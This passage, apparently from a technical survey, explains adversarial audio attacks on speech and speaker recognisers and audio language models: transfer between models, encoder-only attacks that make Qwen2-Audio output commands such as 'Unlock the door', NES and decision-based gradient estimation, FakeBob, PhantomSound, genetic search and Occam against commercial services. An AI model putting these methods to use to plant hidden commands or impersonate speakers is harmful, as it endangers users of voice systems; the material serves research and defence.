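| HuBERT → itself | 21.2% | 25.2% | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| HuBERT → wav2vec 2.0 | 12.0% | 3.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% |

When wav2vec 2.0 was the substitute, the attack caused roughly 40–55% as many additional errors on HuBERT as on wav2vec 2.0. The error rates cover the whole recording, although the attack altered only part of it.

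Xie and colleagues suggest that the way wav2vec 2.0 learns during pretraining makes its perturbations more general than HuBERT's. But Olivier, Abdullah and Raj found that HuBERT was the better substitute in targeted attacks. The attack that Xie and colleagues trained on HuBERT was also weaker on HuBERT itself, which could explain part of its poor transfer. The best substitute may therefore depend on the attack as well as the model.

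Four versions of the live attack had almost no effect on Whisper-small, whose word error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal level of about 4%. Whisper uses spectrograms instead of raw samples, was trained on transcribed speech, and has a decoder that can use surrounding words to correct an error. The test did not vary these differences separately, so any of them could have blocked the transfer.

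*Beyond Waveform Robustness*, another June 2026 study, shows that untargeted attacks can work in the other direction, from Whisper to CTC models. Its attack alters WavLM's representation of a recording, then turns the result back into audio with a vocoder, a network that generates sound. The gradient passes from Whisper-small through the vocoder to the altered representation, so the attack can make only changes that the vocoder can render as speech.

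After 50 steps, the attack produced a word error rate of 75% on Whisper-small. The same audio produced 53% on Whisper-large, 40% on a HuBERT recogniser and 42% on wav2vec 2.0. Attacks that added perturbations directly to the waveform mostly had little effect on the two CTC models. When the researchers removed the part of the loss that attacks the recogniser, Whisper-small's word error rate was only 6.6%, so rebuilding the audio could not by itself have caused the errors.

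This attack can change the waveform more than one that adds a small perturbation to the original samples. It limits the change in WavLM's representation, so the rebuilt waveform can differ from the original by much more than a small ε would allow. Even so, ten listeners judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable, and people who transcribed the altered audio got only 5.5% of the words wrong.

### Public encoders in audio language models

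An attacker doesn't always need a separate substitute model. Many audio language models combine an encoder that processes spoken questions with a language model that writes the answers. A company may keep the language model private but use an openly available encoder. The attacker can then compute exact gradients for the encoder.

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, tested this on Qwen2-Audio, which uses Whisper large-v3's encoder. They synthesised a command and recorded the encoder's output for it. They searched for a single perturbation that would move the encoder's output for many recordings towards its output for the command. The search took 30,000 steps and used no gradients from the language model.

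The attack was targeted, and success required the output to match the command exactly, apart from case, punctuation and spacing. For "Hey Qwen", they also accepted common misspellings of the name. Averaged over three collections of speech that they hadn't used to make the perturbation, the success rates were:

| Target text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" | 72.8% |
| "Unlock the door" | 92.6% |
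| "I will delete your data" | 91.5% |

Random noise within the same limit never produced any of these outputs. The limit was fairly large, at ε = 0.02 per sample. For speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.1, a perturbation of that size at every sample would give an SNR of about 14 dB.

This is gray-box access, because the gradients came from the target's own encoder. The perturbation transferred to new speakers and recordings, but Ziv and colleagues did not test it on a different encoder. If a company fine-tunes a public encoder before using it, the attacker's copy no longer matches the target and is again only a substitute. Untargeted attacks often still work after fine-tuning, as *TransferBreaker* found, but an attack that hides a command might not.

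## Can the gradient be estimated from the model's answers?

An attacker who can query a hidden model can estimate its gradient, but an accurate estimate takes tens of thousands of queries for a few seconds of audio. Most attacks instead make a very rough estimate from a few dozen queries, take a small step and repeat. This works well on speaker recognition systems that return scores. Published attacks on speech recognisers have mostly needed the model's full output probabilities or a target phrase close to the original.

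### One sample at a time

The most direct method is finite differences. The attacker raises a single audio sample by a small amount h, queries the model and divides the change in the loss by h:

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)] / h

Here eᵢ is 1 at sample i and 0 everywhere else. The toy network described earlier has a loss of 1.1 at (0.3, 0.2). Raising the first sample by 0.01 gives a loss of 1.13, so its slope is 3. Raising only the second by the same amount gives 1.11, so its slope is 1. An attacker can therefore recover the gradient, (3, 1), with three queries and no knowledge of the weights.

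Real recordings have far more samples. Taori and colleagues point out that estimating one gradient for five seconds of audio at 16 kHz would take 80,000 queries. At ten queries per second, that is more than two hours, and an iterative attack needs a new gradient at every step.

### Random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the samples at once. The attacker draws a random pattern u, with one number per audio sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Two queries, one with a little of the pattern added and one with it subtracted, give the slope of the loss along u. The attacker multiplies the pattern by this slope and averages the results over n patterns:

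ĝ = average of u · [L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] / (2σ)

σ sets the size of the nudge. When σ is small, the fraction is close to u₁g₁ + u₂g₂ + … + u_N g_N, where N is the number of audio samples. Multiplying by uᵢ gives uᵢ²gᵢ plus a term uᵢuⱼgⱼ for each j ≠ i. Over many random patterns, uᵢ² averages 1 and uᵢuⱼ averages 0, so only gᵢ is left.

In the toy network, suppose the first pattern is (0.5, −1.2). The slope along it is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.2 = 0.3, so it contributes (0.15, −0.36), which has the wrong sign for the second sample. A second pattern, (−1, −0.4), has a slope of −3.4 and contributes (3.4, 1.36). The average of the two contributions is about (1.8, 0.5), which has the right sign for both samples.

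*Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) derives NES from a smoothed loss, the average of L(x + σu) over all random patterns u. When this average is written as an integral over the noisy recordings x + σu, x affects only the probability of each recording. For normal noise, the derivative of that probability with respect to x is the probability times u/σ. The gradient of the smoothed loss is therefore the average of u · L(x + σu)/σ, and pairing each u with −u gives the formula above. The derivation doesn't require L to be smooth, which matters for attacks that have access only to the model's decisions.

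### How accurate is the estimate?

A useful measure of accuracy is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Write |g| for the length of the true gradient. The part of the estimate that lies along g has a length of about |g|, as it should, but the estimate also contains a great deal of noise. Each random pattern has a length of about √N, and the attacker multiplies it by a slope that is typically about |g| in size. When n is much smaller than N, the patterns are nearly perpendicular to one another, so averaging n of them leaves a vector of length |g|√(N/n). Dividing the useful length by the total length gives

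cosine ≈ √(n/N)

For one second of audio and 50 patterns, this is √(50/16,000), or about 0.06, so the estimate is about 87 degrees away from the true gradient.

The next table shows how much an attacker would gain by running FGSM with such estimates on one second of audio if all gradient entries were the same size. It uses the formula 1/√(1 + N/n), which also holds for larger n.

| Random patterns | Queries | Cosine | Signs correct | Share of FGSM's predicted gain |
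|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.06 | 52% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.24 | 60% | 20% |
| 7,300 | 14,600 | 0.56 | 75% | 50% |
| 16,000 | 32,000 | 0.71 | 84% | 68% |

NES doesn't get more accuracy out of each query than finite differences do, although *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), which used NES with projected gradient descent on images, says it needs far fewer queries. If the gradient's entries are equal in magnitude, finite differences on 50 randomly chosen audio samples give the same cosine as NES, about 0.06, with 51 queries instead of 100. With 16,001 queries, finite differences give almost the exact gradient, while NES is still noisy after 32,000.

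In practice, NES has the advantage of changing the loss more than moving one sample at a time does. If the gradient entries are equal, moving all 16,000 samples by about σ typically changes the loss √16,000 ≈ 126 times as much as moving one sample by σ. The larger change is more likely to show up if a service rounds its scores.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which attacks software that reads text in images, notes that estimating the gradient from q random directions takes 2q queries per step, whatever the size of the image. But if q stays fixed, the estimate becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions grows, and a longer recording has more dimensions.

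### Why weak steps add up

A single FGSM step using a gradient estimated from 50 patterns moves every sample by the full ε, about 48% of them in the wrong direction. The perturbation is as loud as one from true FGSM, but its predicted gain is less than a twentieth as large. Even with the exact gradient, one step is often not enough, as the earlier speaker verification results showed.

Many small steps work better because the attacker draws new patterns at each step, so the random errors partly cancel while the small correct part keeps adding up. After T steps, the correct part is T times as large, but the random part is only about √T times as large. If the gradient stayed the same for 100 steps and no sample reached the limit, about 67% of the samples would end up on the right side of their starting value, compared with 52% after one step. The 100 steps would take 10,000 queries, fewer than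 finite differences would need for one full gradient. The attacker would also measure the slope at each new position, which FGSM doesn't do.

An attack doesn't need the whole of the possible gain, either. It can stop as soon as the model gives the wrong answer.

An unevenly spread gradient also helps the attacker. Suppose only 160 of the 16,000 entries matter and they are equal in size. The noise in the NES estimate depends on the length of the whole gradient, which is much shorter here relative to each entry that matters. With 50 patterns the cosine is still 0.06, but about 71% of the important signs are right, and a sign step gets 42% of the predicted gain. Changes to the other 15,840 samples only add noise to the recording.

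### FakeBob

*Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses NES to attack speaker recognition. Its attack, FakeBob, alters one person's recording so that the system accepts it as another person's. The attacker sees the decision and a similarity score for each enrolled speaker.

At each step, FakeBob sends the model 50 noisy copies of the recording, in 25 pairs with opposite noise. It estimates a gradient from the scores, uses the gradient's signs to move every audio sample by a small amount, and clips the total change to ε = 0.002. This is iterated FGSM with an estimated gradient. For a three-second recording, 25 noise patterns would give a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 between the estimated and true gradients.

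The rough estimates were good enough for FakeBob to succeed in 99% of targeted attacks against each of two older types of recogniser, i-vector and GMM, at an SNR of about 31 dB. Both systems could either name an enrolled speaker or reject the voice. The attack took an average of 86 steps, or 4,300 queries, on the i-vector system and 38 steps on the GMM system. It also succeeded every time on a neural recogniser. On the i-vector system, impersonating someone of a different gender took more than four times as many steps as impersonating someone of the same gender.

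These results depended on the loudness limit, ε. In a related test, where the system always names one of the enrolled speakers, halving ε to 0.001 reduced the attack's success rate on the i-vector recogniser from 99% to 41%.

The attacker also has to find the acceptance threshold, which the system doesn't reveal. If the attacker guesses too low, the attack can stop at a recording that the system still rejects. Guessing much too high wastes queries.

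FakeBob estimates the threshold by running a preliminary attack. It starts from a rejected voice, sets a goal slightly above that voice's best score and uses NES to reach it. If the system still rejects the voice, FakeBob raises the goal and continues. The estimate is the score at which the system first accepts the voice. On the i-vector system, FakeBob estimated a true threshold of 1.45 as 1.47, and the error was at most 0.03 for all five thresholds tested. Each estimate took 10 to 13 minutes.

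Chen and colleagues compared NES with particle swarm search, which doesn't estimate a gradient. The search keeps a group of candidate perturbations and moves each one towards the best position it has found itself and the best that any of them has found. With 50 candidates and a similar maximum number of queries, it succeeded in 33% of attacks, compared with 99% for NES. The difference depended on the starting score:

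| Target speaker's score before the attack | NES | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 or lower | 96.3% | 0% |
| −0.5 to 0 | 100% | 5.3% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 100% | 17.6% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 94.1% | 100% |

Particle swarm search did well only when the recording was already close to acceptance. Even a poor gradient estimate gives a direction for changing the whole recording, which seems to matter most when the recording is far from acceptance. This test used one version of particle swarm search on one recogniser, so a better search could narrow the gap with gradient estimation.

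FakeBob needs detailed scores, but Microsoft Azure returned only a decision and one of three confidence levels, which rarely change when the audio changes slightly. Chen and colleagues therefore made the examples on their own GMM system and relied on transfer to Azure, which worked for 26% of targeted attacks at an SNR of just 6.8 dB. In the 2023 survey of commercial voice systems, Wang and colleagues tried FakeBob examples, ten made on each of two recognisers, against Google's assistant, Siri and Bixby, which only accept or reject a voice. None worked. The attack again depended on transfer because it couldn't query these assistants for scores, so the survey doesn't show that NES itself failed.

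### Searching a smaller space

Since the cosine is about √(n/N), an attacker can also improve the estimate by reducing N. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces N by changing the input of a speech synthesiser instead of the audio samples. The synthesiser takes a short list of numbers describing a voice and produces speech in that voice, so NES has to estimate slopes only for those numbers.

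They tested three search spaces on five open speaker recognition models, with 100 target voices and at most 50,000 queries per attack. The easier threshold is the one at which a system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speakers. The table gives averages over the five models, counting queries only for successful attacks:

| What NES changes | Easier threshold: success, queries | Stricter threshold: success, queries |
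|---|---|---|
| Audio samples | 100%, 6,300 | 100%, 13,600 |
| Voice numbers of YourTTS, an existing synthesiser | 97%, 4,400 | 72.6%, 11,000 |
| Voice numbers of a retrained synthesiser | 100%, 300 | 100%, 800 |

Using fewer dimensions helped only a little by itself. With YourTTS, changing the numbers that describe a voice doesn't reliably produce a matching change in the numbers a recogniser computes from the speech, so the attack often stalled below the stricter threshold. Hwang and colleagues retrained the synthesiser so that a local recogniser would recover the same numbers from the generated speech. They also trained it to preserve the distances between different voices. Without the distance training, the success rate on one of the five models was only 6% at the stricter threshold.

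The local recogniser allowed an attack that needs even fewer queries. If two recognisers arrange voices in similar ways, each score from the target gives an approximate linear equation for the numbers that represent the victim's voice on the local recogniser. Solving the equations from 50 queries and synthesising speech from the solution fooled the five models 62–92% of the time at the easier threshold and 17–60% at the stricter one. This attack doesn't estimate a gradient step by step, and its success is limited by how similarly the two recognisers arrange voices.

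These attacks produce a new synthetic voice that the system accepts, and none of them had to stay close to an original recording. The results therefore don't show that 300 queries would be enough to hide a change in someone else's speech.

### Speech recognisers with full output

An attacker who can read all of a speech recogniser's output probabilities can estimate the gradient of the CTC loss. Taori and colleagues do this in the second phase of their attack, using finite differences on 100 randomly chosen audio samples at each step. They wait until the transcript is almost right because the recording then needs changes in only a few places. In a five-second clip, 100 samples are 0.125% of the audio, so most steps miss most of the places that need changing.

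Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack With Low Perturbation Against End-to-End Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the important samples instead of picking them at random. They computed the CTC loss gradient for a two-second clip and three target phrases. Most samples had a gradient near zero, and only about 5% had one at least 80% as large as the maximum, so a hundred samples picked at random would include about five of these.

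Their Monte Carlo gradient sign attack searches for them with a tree. The tree's root contains every sample in the recording. The attack splits the samples at random into branches, nudges a few small groups from each branch and measures how much the loss falls. It keeps splitting the more promising branches, with a bonus for those it has rarely visited, until only small groups of samples remain.

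Changing a group of samples together takes few queries, but slopes of opposite sign within the group cancel out. The tree search reduces this problem because it favours groups where raising every sample lowers the loss, so most of the selected samples have slopes of the same sign. A few more queries on overlapping subsets identify most of the exceptions. More than 80% of the estimated signs were correct, though this figure covers only the selected samples. The attack then takes a sign step on those samples, along with some that moved consistently in earlier steps, and leaves the rest of the recording unchanged.

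Within 300,000 queries, the attack made DeepSpeech output target phrases such as "Open the Door" and "Hello World" for 98% of clips from one speech collection and 99% from another. NES also succeeded on this task, but its SNR was below 18 dB, probably in part because it changes every sample at every step. Tree search by itself gave a smaller improvement, raising the success rate within 50,000 queries from 71% with randomly chosen samples to 79%.

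The tree search relies on the same full output probabilities, which ordinary services don't return.

Estimated gradients are also noisy when used to fine-tune a speech recogniser. *ZO-ASR* (2025) does this by nudging the model's weights in random directions, which uses less memory than backpropagation. One random direction per update can be enough for simple classification, but the estimates vary too much for speech recognition, so the method combines several. An attack estimates gradients for audio samples instead of weights, but it reduces the noise in the same way.

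### Estimating from decisions alone

If the model returns only a label or transcript, a small change to the recording usually leaves the answer the same, so the estimated gradient is zero. Near a decision boundary, though, some small changes do alter the answer. This helps because NES estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss. Although the answer jumps at the boundary, the share of noisy copies that get the attacker's chosen answer changes gradually as the recording changes.

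A typical attack starts with audio that the model already gets wrong, even if it sounds nothing like the original. Liu and colleagues describe how the attacker then uses binary search to find a point close to the boundary. The attacker tries the midpoint between two recordings on opposite sides, keeps the half that still contains the boundary, and repeats. Ten queries reduce the distance between the two recordings by a factor of about a thousand.

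At the boundary, the attacker adds a different random pattern to the recording for each query. The attacker then multiplies each pattern by +1 if the model gave the wanted answer and by −1 if it didn't. The average of the results points roughly straight across the boundary. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an image attack of this kind, HopSkipJump, which combines such estimates with binary search to bring the altered image closer to the original.

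In high dimensions, knowing only which side of the boundary each copy falls on keeps about 80% of the accuracy. *QEBA* (2020) proves that if the patterns are perpendicular to one another, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is c√(n/N), where n is the number of queries, N is the number of input values, and c lies between 0.64 and 1. In high dimensions c is about 0.8. For a photograph with about 150,000 values, 100 queries give a cosine of about 0.02. Restricting the patterns to a smaller space that holds more of the gradient raised it to about 0.06.

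The calculation assumes the starting point is on the boundary. If the recording is two typical nudges away from it, only about 2% of the noisy copies will cross, and nearly all the queries will return the same answer. The attacker therefore needs additional queries to find the boundary again after each move.

In speech recognition, two commands may not share a boundary. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PhantomSound*, mixed recordings of "stop" and "backward" and sent the result to Google's speech service, which returned no text. An image service given a mixture of a cat and a dog still returned "cat" with 89% confidence. If a recogniser returns nothing for a mixture of two commands, the attacker can't tell which way to change the audio.

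PhantomSound reaches the target transcript through intermediate words. It adds pieces of speech 50 to 300 milliseconds long and keeps a piece if it brings the transcript closer to the target. In Guo and colleagues' example, "stop" becomes "stopwhat", then "stalk what", "back what" and finally "backward". This first stage is a gradient-free search. The attack then estimates a gradient from decisions near the boundary to make the added sound quieter.

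Most of the queries go into these estimates. Earlier methods typically used each estimate for a single small step, whereas PhantomSound keeps moving in the same direction until the attack stops working before making a new estimate. Reuse doesn't make an estimate more accurate, and with the 30 patterns that Guo and colleagues used for untargeted attacks, its cosine with the true gradient would be only about 0.03 for a one-second command. But the starting sound is much louder than it needs to be, so even a poor direction can allow several useful steps.

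Untargeted attacks on four commercial speech services needed about 300 queries each. Google's service, which most often returned no transcript for unclear audio, took the most queries on average (345), while Amazon's, which always returned one, took the fewest (215). Targeted attacks took about 1,500 queries and succeeded 68% of the time.

Most of the targets that Guo and colleagues list changed one word of a short command, such as "turn right" to "turn left". Changing "call mom" to "call 911" worked on two of the four services. Guo and colleagues attribute the failures to the limited length and variety of their speech pieces, which suggests that the initial search matters at least as much as the estimated gradient. The gradient estimate can make a successful perturbation quieter, but the attacker first has to find audio that the service transcribes as the chosen text.

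## How do attacks work without any gradient?

An attacker can improve a perturbation without computing or estimating a gradient by making random changes and keeping those that bring the model's answer closer to the goal. The attacker only needs a way to rank the results, such as the model's score for a chosen word. This search works well on models that recognise a few separate words. It is much less reliable at making a full speech recogniser return a chosen phrase, so some later attacks start with real speech containing the phrase, or vary something other than individual audio samples.

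### A genetic algorithm, step by step

A genetic algorithm is a search modelled on natural selection. Suppose an attacker wants a keyword model to return "no" for a recording of "yes", and the model currently gives "no" a probability of 0.02. To keep the example small, the recording has only four audio samples. The attacker starts with a population of four random perturbations and queries the model with each altered recording. The score is the probability of "no":

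| Perturbation | Change to the four samples | Score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, 0, −2, 0 | 0.05 | 21% |
| B | 0, −4, 0, +1 | 0.03 | 14% |
| C | 0, +2, −3, 0 | 0.10 | 56% |
| D | −1, 0, 0, +4 | 0.01 | 9% |

In the next step, selection, the attacker draws pairs of parents at random, favouring those with higher scores. The attacker calculates the chances in the table by dividing each score by a constant called the temperature (here 0.05), raising e to the result, and dividing by the total for all four candidates. A lower temperature gives the best candidate a greater advantage. Weak candidates keep a small chance, so the population doesn't become uniform too soon.

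Crossover then mixes the two parents. A child of A and C might take its first change from A and the rest from C, giving (+3, +2, −3, 0). Mutation adds random noise to a few samples, for example by changing the last 0 to +1. The attacker makes enough children to replace the whole population, queries the model with them and starts again. The search ends when the model returns "no" or the attacker reaches a generation limit.

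Crossover gives some children the useful changes of both parents, and the next round of selection favours those children. It doesn't raise the average score by itself. If each sample contributed to the score separately, the average child would score halfway between its parents. Mutation adds changes that nothing in the population has yet.

Selection makes poor use of the model's answers. For one second of audio with 16,000 gradient entries of equal size, the best of 100 random sign patterns would typically get about 2% of FGSM's predicted gain. The gradient estimate from the previous section gets 4.5% with the same number of queries, because it averages all the answers and reverses the patterns that lower the score. But a genetic algorithm only has to rank candidates, so it can use almost any score, including a count of wrong letters.

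### Ten spoken words

Alzantot and colleagues ran their genetic algorithm against a small convolutional network that recognises ten spoken words, such as "yes", "left" and "stop", and classifies about 90% of normal recordings correctly. The attacker sees the probability of every label and scores each candidate recording by the target word's probability.

The attack changed only the last eight of the 16 bits that store each audio sample, so no sample could move by more than 255 on a scale that runs to 32,767. This limit, an ε of about 0.008, is close to the 0.01 at which FGSM ruined the transcripts of two open recognisers.

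The experiment used 50 recordings of each of ten words. Each recording was attacked nine times, each time to make the model hear a different one of the other nine words, for a total of 4,500 attacks. Within 500 generations, 87% of the attacks succeeded. The median time was 37 seconds on a desktop computer with one graphics card. When the goal was any wrong word rather than a specific one, every attack succeeded.

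Alzantot and colleagues then asked 23 people to label successful examples and collected 1,500 answers. The listeners chose the original word 89% of the time, the attacker's word 0.6% of the time and something else 9.4% of the time. The researchers give no figure for unaltered recordings, so some of the errors may be ordinary mishearing. The test measured only whether people could still recognise the word, and they may well have heard the noise.

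### Two words on DeepSpeech

Later in 2018, Taori and colleagues tried to extend the method to DeepSpeech. They used the same 100 recordings as Carlini and Wagner, but with much shorter targets, each two random words from the 1,000 most common in English. They scored candidates by the CTC loss for the target and let only the best become parents. Their mutations added noise only above 7 kHz, where human hearing is less sensitive.

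They also changed how often mutations occur. A genetic algorithm can get stuck when no single mutation helps, even if several together would. If mutations are rare, a change that is useful only in combination usually disappears before the others arrive. Taori and colleagues' "momentum mutation" updates the probability p of a mutation after every generation:

new p = α × old p + β / |current best score − previous best score|

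Here α and β are constants. When the best score hardly changes, the denominator is small and p rises. With α = 0.99, β = 0.001 and an old p of 0.05, a score improvement of 1 leaves p at about 0.05, while an improvement of 0.01 raises it to about 0.15. The search therefore makes more random changes when it stalls than when it is making progress.

DeepSpeech returned exactly the target phrase for 22% of the recordings after 1,000 generations and for 35% after 3,000. These figures include a final stage of gradient estimation, so the genetic algorithm alone would presumably have done worse. When Zheng and colleagues reran the attack on DeepSpeech with other recordings, it succeeded for only one clip in ten from each of three collections.

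Taori and colleagues also report a text similarity of 89.25%, which makes the failures look closer to the target than they were. The final transcripts were 2.3 character edits from the target on average. Taori and colleagues calculated similarity by dividing the number of edits by the length of the original transcript, which was usually longer than the two-word target. Dividing by the target's length instead would give a similarity of 77% for a ten-character target.

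The 94.6% audio similarity is also less impressive than it seems. It is a correlation between the original and altered waveforms, and if the added noise is unrelated to the speech, a correlation of 0.946 corresponds to an SNR of only about 9 dB. However, noise above 7 kHz is harder to hear than its power suggests.

### Why a phrase is harder than a keyword

A model that classifies recordings into ten words can make only nine different errors on each one, so a random error produces the attacker's chosen word one time in nine. Two words drawn from a list of 1,000 can form nearly a million phrases, and DeepSpeech can also return strings of letters that aren't words. Random errors in DeepSpeech's output therefore almost never produce the target phrase.

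The CTC loss is also less informative than a keyword model's score. A keyword model gives one probability for the target word, and any change that raises it helps. The CTC loss depends on how well the whole recording fits the target phrase, so a mutation that improves one letter and damages another can leave the loss about the same. The loss then doesn't show that half of the mutation was worth keeping.

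As with transfer, a search can get most of the letters right and still usually miss the phrase, because all of them have to be right at the same time.

Random mutation works worst near the end of an attack. When nine letters out of ten are right, a change that affects a random letter will hit a correct one nine times out of ten. Taori and colleagues switched to gradient estimation at this point for a similar reason. Longer recordings make every stage harder because there are more audio samples to search.

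### Searching with only the transcript

Taori and colleagues needed DeepSpeech's full output to compute the CTC loss. The attack in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (Khare, Aralikatte and Mani, 2018) needed only the transcript. It gave each candidate two scores. The first is the number of edits between the candidate's transcript and the target text, or the original text in an untargeted attack. The second is the distance between the MFCCs of the altered and original audio.

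Khare and colleagues scored candidates on wrong letters and added noise, and preferred one candidate to another when it was at least as good on both scores and better on one. This avoided the fixed weighting between the two that a single combined score would need. Two candidates can both survive if each is better on a different score. Many small changes leave the transcript the same, and the acoustic score then lets the attack choose the candidate that sounds closest to the original.

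The search started with 100 noisy copies of each recording and ran for up to 50 generations. Untargeted attacks reportedly raised DeepSpeech's word error rate by 980%. The underlying figures make sense only as counts of wrong words. DeepSpeech went from 0.5 wrong words per recording to 5.4, on phrases of about five words, so it got nearly everything wrong. The recogniser from the Kaldi toolkit went from 1.0 to 4.7.

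Targeted attacks brought transcripts closer to the chosen text but often didn't match it. The better of two search methods left an average of 1.5 wrong words per transcript on DeepSpeech, and both methods left an average of 3.3 on Kaldi. One recording meant to be transcribed as "all of these" came out as "all of these shapes". Khare and colleagues don't report how often the transcript matched the target exactly.

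The untargeted examples transferred to some extent, even though the search never used a substitute's gradient. Examples made on Kaldi raised DeepSpeech's number of wrong words from 0.5 to 3.6, while examples made on DeepSpeech raised Kaldi's from 1.0 to 1.9. In a listening test, 27 people did no better than guessing at telling original from altered audio, although 27% reported ticks in the background.

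Particle swarm search moves its candidates towards the best positions found so far instead of breeding them. It did much worse than NES in the FakeBob experiments. SirenAttack (Du et al., 2020) applied particle swarm search to audio. Zheng and colleagues list a 100% success rate for SirenAttack on speaker recognition, where it used the model's scores, and the same rate on speech recognition, where it used gradients.

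Biolková and Nguyen (2022), in *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, trained a small neural network to make the search less random. Their attack is untargeted and needs only transcripts. It first picks some random directions in which to change a recording and measures how far the recording must move in each direction before the transcript becomes wrong. The network learns to predict this distance from the direction.

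The attack then looks for a direction with a short predicted distance, using only the gradient of the attacker's own predictor. It measures the true distance by querying the recogniser, adds the result to the training data and retrains the predictor. Unlike the usual substitute model, the predictor never transcribes anything. It has to learn only one number per direction for one recording, so it needs much less training data.

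Biolková and Nguyen tested the attack on a Transformer recogniser with 100 recordings of read English. When they allowed each sample to change by up to 0.1, a loose limit, about 100 queries were enough for a high success rate. After 5,000 queries, the average perturbation had a peak of 0.028. An older attack that estimates gradient signs from the model's decisions reached the same peak with the same number of queries, so the predictor's advantage was mainly in the early queries. Biolková and Nguyen counted the attack as successful if the transcript changed at all, and the success rate fell when they required more wrong words.

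### Occam: starting from the command

Zheng and colleagues' attack, Occam, avoids the hardest part of a targeted attack by starting with synthesised speech of the command, which the target service already transcribes correctly. It then makes the audio more and more like an innocent recording, such as a song, while checking that the service still returns the command. The attacker needs only the final text from the service.

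Occam first uses binary search to find a mixture of the two recordings close to the point where the service stops returning the command. It then repeatedly changes the mixture at random and moves it slightly towards the song, keeping each new version only if it is closer to the song and the service still returns the command. After each success, it makes larger random changes to the samples that changed most in that step.

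This kind of search becomes inefficient when the audio has around 100,000 samples. Occam therefore divides the samples into groups and improves one group at a time while keeping the others fixed. A group can be a stretch of neighbouring samples, a random selection, or samples chosen by how similar or different their typical changes are. Occam tries several groupings, uses the successful ones more often, and adjusts the group size during the search.

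Zheng and colleagues tested ten commands, such as "open the door" and "call my wife", on the speech services of Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek. They allowed 10,000 queries per example on Google and 30,000 on the others. They ran several other decision-only attacks for comparison, and asked 37 volunteers to listen to examples made with a larger number of queries:

| Attack | Successful examples | Average SNR | Heard talking | Recognised most of the command after two listens |
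|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occam | 50 of 50 | 14.4 dB | 27% | 15% |
| Boundary attack (random steps) | 50 of 50 | 8.5 dB | 60% | 34% |
| Evolutionary attack without groups | 50 of 50 | 7.1 dB | 69% | 41% |
| Differential evolution | 50 of 50 | 6.4 dB | 74% | 42% |
| HopSkipJump (estimated gradient) | 50 of 50 | 6.3 dB | 69% | 41% |

All five attacks have a perfect success rate because they start with audio that already fools the model and never accept a version that fails. The loudness of the perturbation and the listening test are therefore better ways to compare them. Occam uses much the same search as the evolutionary attack without groups, but its perturbations had less than a fifth of the power, so dividing the problem into groups seems to account for most of the reduction. HopSkipJump's estimated gradients gave it no advantage over ordinary random search.

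The commands in Occam's examples were still fairly easy to notice. In a separate test, 30 volunteers heard talking in 37% of cases at an SNR of 14 dB and in 95% at 6 dB. The SNR of the examples also varied between services, from 10.7 dB on Microsoft's to 17.8 dB on Alibaba's. Zheng and colleagues tried 60 other commands on Alibaba's service, and all of them worked, at an average SNR of 17.3 dB.

Dividing the samples into groups helped much less in untargeted attacks. After 200 queries, Occam's examples had SNRs of 29 to 40 dB, depending on the service, and those from the evolutionary attack without groups had SNRs at most 2 dB lower. Occam also attacked Microsoft's and Jingdong's speaker recognition services, starting from a recording of the target speaker. All 40 of those examples succeeded, with an average SNR of 14.1 dB.

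*Attacks as Defenses* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 attacks to find ones that could protect audio CAPTCHAs, the listening tests that websites use to keep out bots. It classed only two as gradient-free, Alzantot and colleagues' and Taori and colleagues', and rejected both for this purpose. The published tests of those two attacks used open models. The comparison doesn't include Occam, whose results show that a gradient-free search can also produce chosen commands on commercial services if the attacker can start from speech of the command and send thousands of queries.

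Zheng and colleagues also describe NI-Occam, an attack that makes its examples without sending any queries. It does use gradients, taken from a Kaldi model, to build the important parts of a spoken command into a song. Played from about 15 centimetres away, these examples succeeded in 26 of 50 attempts on five voice assistants. A plain mixture of song and command succeeded in ten, even though its command was louder.

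### Attacks on shared signal processing

Different speech recognisers often prepare audio in similar ways, even if their neural networks have little in common. An attacker can exploit these shared steps without knowing the network's weights. *Hear “No Evil”, See “Kenansville”* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) suggests that recognisers rely on parts of the speech signal that people don't need in order to understand the words. The paper's attack removes some of these parts.

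One version of the attack uses a Fourier transform to split the audio into frequencies, sets the weakest ones to zero and converts the rest back into sound. The attacker checks the transcript and adjusts how much to remove. The perturbation is the removed sound with its sign reversed, so its loudness is easy to calculate. Removing 1% of the power gives an SNR of 20 dB.

The logarithm in the usual audio features probably helps explain why such a small loss matters. If the energy in a frequency band falls to one ten-thousandth of its original value, its natural logarithm falls by 9.2, however quiet the band was. A listener may not notice the loss of a quiet band, but the features the network receives change a great deal.

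The attack needed fewer than 15 queries per example and caused errors in up to 100% of cases, in both speech and speaker recognition. Vowels were especially vulnerable. In an online listening test, Abdullah and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how people perceived the original and altered audio. The examples also transferred to other systems and still worked after passing through a mobile phone network. But the attack is untargeted, so the attacker can't choose which wrong words the system outputs.

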